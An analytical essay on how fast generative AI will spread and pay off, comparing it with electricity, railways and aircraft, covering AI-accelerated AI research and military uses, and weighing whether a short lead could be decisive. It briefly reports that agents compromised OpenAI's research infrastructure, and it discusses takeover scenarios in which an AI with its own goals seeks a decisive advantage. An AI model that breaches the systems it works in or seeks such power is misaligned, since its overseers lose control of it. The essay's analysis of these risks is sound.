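*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a historian's conference talk published by How to Think About Technology, goes further and calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring. That is a fair description of the first four years but weak evidence about the next ten, because we would see wide, shallow use and narrow gains at this point whether the payoff lag was ten years or forty.

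### Why AI might not need forty years

The electricity analogy has drawn four main replies, and they are not equally good.

AI runs on networks and devices that people already have. Edison had to dig up streets before he could sell any current, whereas anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day of its release. How much this speeds up the adoption of AI depends on why American factories were slow to electrify. If the main reason was a shortage of cheap current, as Fiszbein and colleagues argue, AI should avoid much of that delay. If it was old buildings and equipment, as Paul David thought, AI should avoid less of it, though a company's old software is probably easier to replace than a four-storey mill.

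AI is also getting cheaper much faster than electricity did. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

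They put this at 54 times the pace at which electricity became cheaper over the century to 1973. That average understates how fast electricity's price fell in its best years, which came early. But even in 1912–20, when its real price fell by 10 percent a year, it became cheaper only about one twenty-fourth as fast on a logarithmic scale.

It is uncertain exactly how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Roodman and Bye find that the fall slows as a level of performance ages, from 66 percent a quarter at first to 32 percent two years later. All of these rates are much faster than the fall in the price of electricity.

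This reply may be wrong to assume that price holds firms back. Driving the machinery made up perhaps 5 percent of a factory's costs in 1900, so cheaper power alone could save little. A firm that uses AI to assess insurance claims also has to pay people to check the results and deal with customers whose claims the AI got wrong, and those costs do not fall 13-fold a year. A cheap model can still make new uses worthwhile, much as cheap electricity let small workshops afford motors.

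A more original reply is that AI can do part of the work of adopting AI. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, but an AI agent can itself write the software that connects it to a company's records, or explain a new procedure to staff. There is some evidence for this inside AI companies. In OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026), staff describe coding agents as very good at fixing problems with the company's research systems. Attendance has fallen at the office hours where several teams helped researchers with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements.

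OpenAI's researchers are among the easiest users for an AI company to serve. AI companies still send staff to help other customers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI's engineers work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their business. In 1905, Detroit Edison likewise sent staff to help customers fit electric motors to theirs.

### AI that speeds up AI research

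The remaining reply is that AI systems now carry out AI research themselves, which has no parallel in the older histories. Electricity helped to make better electrical equipment, but people still had to design it.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) states that the company's agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Such learning is one of the complementary changes that earlier technologies needed, and here it took months.

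METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that models from Anthropic, an AI company, were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to weigh because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

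A standard piece of arithmetic shows why fast agents need not mean equally fast progress. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of AI research becomes ten times as fast, research overall becomes 1.8 times as fast. If that half took no time at all, the speed would only double. For a much larger speedup, AI has to take over the parts that people still do. OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck, and in its September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

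The same formula applies to adoption. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to reorganise around AI. Three of those years go on writing and testing software, and the other seven go on approval, training, and arguments about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Doing the software part ten times as fast would cut the total to 7.3 years.

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research by AI leads to superhuman systems within a few years. He thinks his main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. They barely discuss it because, as they explain in their guide, the bottlenecks they care about are outside the AI, so a better AI does not remove them. They also wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. That now looks too confident, though people still set OpenAI's research priorities. Their argument about bottlenecks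 still holds for hospitals and courts, but it is much weaker for AI research, where the same organisation develops and deploys the technology and can change its own rules quickly.

### Regulation, safety and organisation

Work in which mistakes can do serious harm changes slowly for good reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay gives the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Failures like this give regulators and hospitals reason to insist on long trials, and a more capable model may still have to go through them.

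Safety concerns can also slow AI developers. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. New restrictions in August cut the computing power going to its Astra models by a further 59 percent in a week, but researchers' shift to other models offset about 85 percent of the fall. The restrictions slowed work on Astra but left total computing use almost unchanged, which is relevant to proposals for similar rules across a whole industry.

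Trials and other checks that slow the adoption of a new technology are weakest in a race. A hospital loses little to nearby hospitals by waiting a year for a trial, but a government may skip the trial if it thinks a rival is about to gain a military advantage. The armies of the First World War did this when they sent new aircraft to the front within months.

### How fast armed forces and attackers have taken it up

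Individual military uses of AI have come quickly. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, and by early 2024 American forces were using it to help choose targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how one US Army corps built its targeting work around Maven. About 20 people could do what took some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The corps reached this efficiency through years of repeated exercises, with software engineers working beside the soldiers.

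In Ukraine the need was more urgent. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that drones able to steer themselves over the last stretch, where jamming cuts the link to the pilot, hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones without this ability. Yet only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced.

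General access is also spreading fast. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial chatbots to its three million staff, and more than a million had used it within a couple of months. That adoption is impressive, but it is almost no evidence of greater fighting power.

So far, the military use of AI resembles that of electricity, which armed forces used for specific tasks long before it changed whole armies. Nobody can yet tell whether AI will change whole armies faster than electricity did.

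Criminals and hackers have adopted AI faster than armies. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within about three months, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models. The attackers had no procurement office and no old equipment to write off, and they lost very little when an attempt failed. The agency also said that the attacks were not a new kind and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Adopting AI quickly let attackers carry out more attacks but did not give them a decisive advantage.

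### Whether spreading AI matters more than inventing it

Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools widely, not by inventing the most. He concludes that, with AI, a country should worry less about having the best model and more about training many people to put ordinary models to use.

Ding has only three historical cases to support his theory, and current adoption figures are a poor test of it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) estimated that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, against 28 percent in the United States, yet the Emirates are not about to become a superpower. The theory concerns depth of use among rivals of roughly similar size, so the easily available statistics, which count users, do not measure what it is about.

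The theory also depends on inventors being unable to keep the technology to themselves. Germany, Britain, France and the United States all had power stations within two years of one another. AI companies, by contrast, can use a new model internally before they sell it, and a government can restrict exports of the chips that run it. Russia imported its high-voltage transformers until the First World War cut off the supply. A country that had rebuilt its economy around another country's models might also be cut off, and it would have more to lose than Russia did.

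AI's potential to improve itself is the bigger challenge to Ding's view. If AI mostly makes law firms and warehouses more productive, wide use should matter most, as he says. But if its largest effect is to speed up the invention of better AI, the gains could be concentrated in two or three laboratories well before the rest of the economy has reorganised. METR's estimate suggests that some of this is happening, but it doesn't show that the effect will outweigh the slower gains from ordinary use.

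### Whether a short lead could be decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, which is much more than an advantage that settles one war. He argued that whether the leading project gets one depends on how the gap between first and second compares with how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, he found gaps that usually ran from a few months to a few years, including the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. Several projects will therefore go through the takeoff at the same time if it lasts decades, but the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started if it lasts days or weeks.

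Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to states in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in military technology over Iraq in 1991, which he put at 20 to 30 years. The claim depends on AI doing decades of research in about a year.

Some of the logic is sound. If a follower repeats the leader's progress L months later, the gap in ability is the progress the leader makes in those L months. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, a six-month lead is worth about as much as an eleven-month lead used to be.

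But research has to become weapons, factories or some other form of power before it can dominate anybody. Suppose the leader needs D₁ months to put a capability to use and the follower needs D₂. The leader then has an advantage in the field for

L + D₂ − D₁ months

If both sides need 24 months to put an advance into use, a six-month lead in the laboratory becomes a six-month lead in the field two years later. Slow adoption therefore does not remove a lead. But if the follower is better organised and needs only 15 months, it fields the technology three months before the leader. Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers in roughly this way, though over decades. A poorly organised follower lengthens the leader's advantage, as France did for Prussia.

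In these precedents, short leads won campaigns but never lasting domination. Japan's carriers dominated the Pacific for six months. Control of the air over France changed hands every six to nine months without ending the war. Prussia's wars were short, but its lead in using railways lasted about twenty years, and even that lead made Germany stronger without giving it world domination. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not try to use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom discusses that case and suggests that an AI with its own goals might have fewer scruples and doubts than a human government, so American restraint is only limited evidence that such an AI would hold back.

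*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that saw a rival heading for such an advantage would sabotage the rival's data centres, by hacking if possible and with missiles if necessary. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would shorten any lead, provided that the state could tell in time what was happening in its rival's laboratories. METR had employee-like access to Anthropic and still found much of the evidence open to several readings, so there is reason to doubt that a foreign spy service would do better.

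The precedents are therefore decent evidence against a decisive advantage if research and production move at close to their past speeds. They don't rule one out if AI makes both many times faster, because no earlier technology did that. A decisive advantage would then depend mainly on whether factories, weapons tests and supply chains sped up along with the research, and a lead of months leaves little time for that.

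### Whether AI will narrow the gaps

Horowitz expected technologies that civilian companies develop to spread quickly between armed forces, and AI fits his description better than railways did. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A state that cannot train a leading model can therefore download one that matches the best models of a year earlier, whereas few countries in 1871 could have copied Prussia's General Staff so easily.

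The number of AI agents a state can run depends on its computing power as well as its model. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world could soon run up to nearly two billion agents, if they used models that need little computing power. A state with the same model as its rival but a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth as many agents. Germany was in this position with battleships before 1914, when it matched the Dreadnought's design but Britain built more such ships.

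Chips are harder to spread than software. Stewart also cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, and trade data that suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The smuggling supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that export controls can be evaded and that buyers will pay a good deal to evade them.

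AI may well narrow gaps in tasks that need little more than a moderately good model, as the hackers found. It seems less likely to do so where the advantage comes from running enormous numbers of agents or reorganising a large army. Ding and Dafoe object that an army does not know how to use a technology just because it has bought it, and this applies to GenAI.mil as much as it did to dynamos.

### Three cases chosen because they succeeded

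These arguments all rest on placing AI in a class of past technologies and assuming it will follow their usual course, so the result depends on which technologies are included. Railways, electricity and aircraft typically took a few decades to produce a national or military payoff, but the atomic bomb destroyed a city three weeks after its first test. If the bomb is included, the range runs from three weeks to about forty years, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

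Narayanan and Kapoor say we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay on Substack, objects that they infer from "impacts arrive gradually" that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. Gradual early effects do not show that AI is normal, since something quite new could also start slowly. The objection is logically sound, but it does not offer a better set of precedents, and critics who compare AI to the arrival of a new intelligent species have even fewer cases to draw on.

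The choice of precedents is also a problem. Writers use railways, electricity and aircraft because all three transformed the world, but airships also attracted governments, money and confident forecasts before largely disappearing. A list that leaves out the failures cannot show how likely a promising technology is to bring an advantage. It also makes the wait look shorter than it was for a typical investor or general, since many waited for an advantage that never came. Another bias makes the wait look longer. Electricity is famous among economists because its benefits came late, while inventions with immediate benefits get less attention because they present no paradox to explain.

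Even if railways, electric power and aviation were a perfect reference class for AI, they would leave its speed quite uncertain. If AI were a random draw from the same distribution as these three cases, it would be equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in speed. It would therefore have a one in four chance of being faster than all three and the same chance of being slower than all three, so neither outcome should be very surprising.

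Technologies have also spread faster over time, but that trend can't be extended in a straight line to AI. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the adoption lag shrinks by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology appears, and electricity's lag is 57 years from 1882. The same rule gives a technology of 2022 a lag of minus three years, so if AI is dated to 2022, it would have reached the average country in 2019, before it appeared.

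The causes of delay in the precedents are a better guide to AI than the number of years the delays lasted. Factories waited for cheap electricity, for old equipment to wear out, and for people who knew how to lay out an electric plant. A software company in 2026 faces hardly any such obstacles and has adopted AI quickly. A hospital has cheap access to the models but still has old systems, strict rules and few people who know how to redesign its work. An army faces the same obstacles, and an enemy may not give it time to overcome them.
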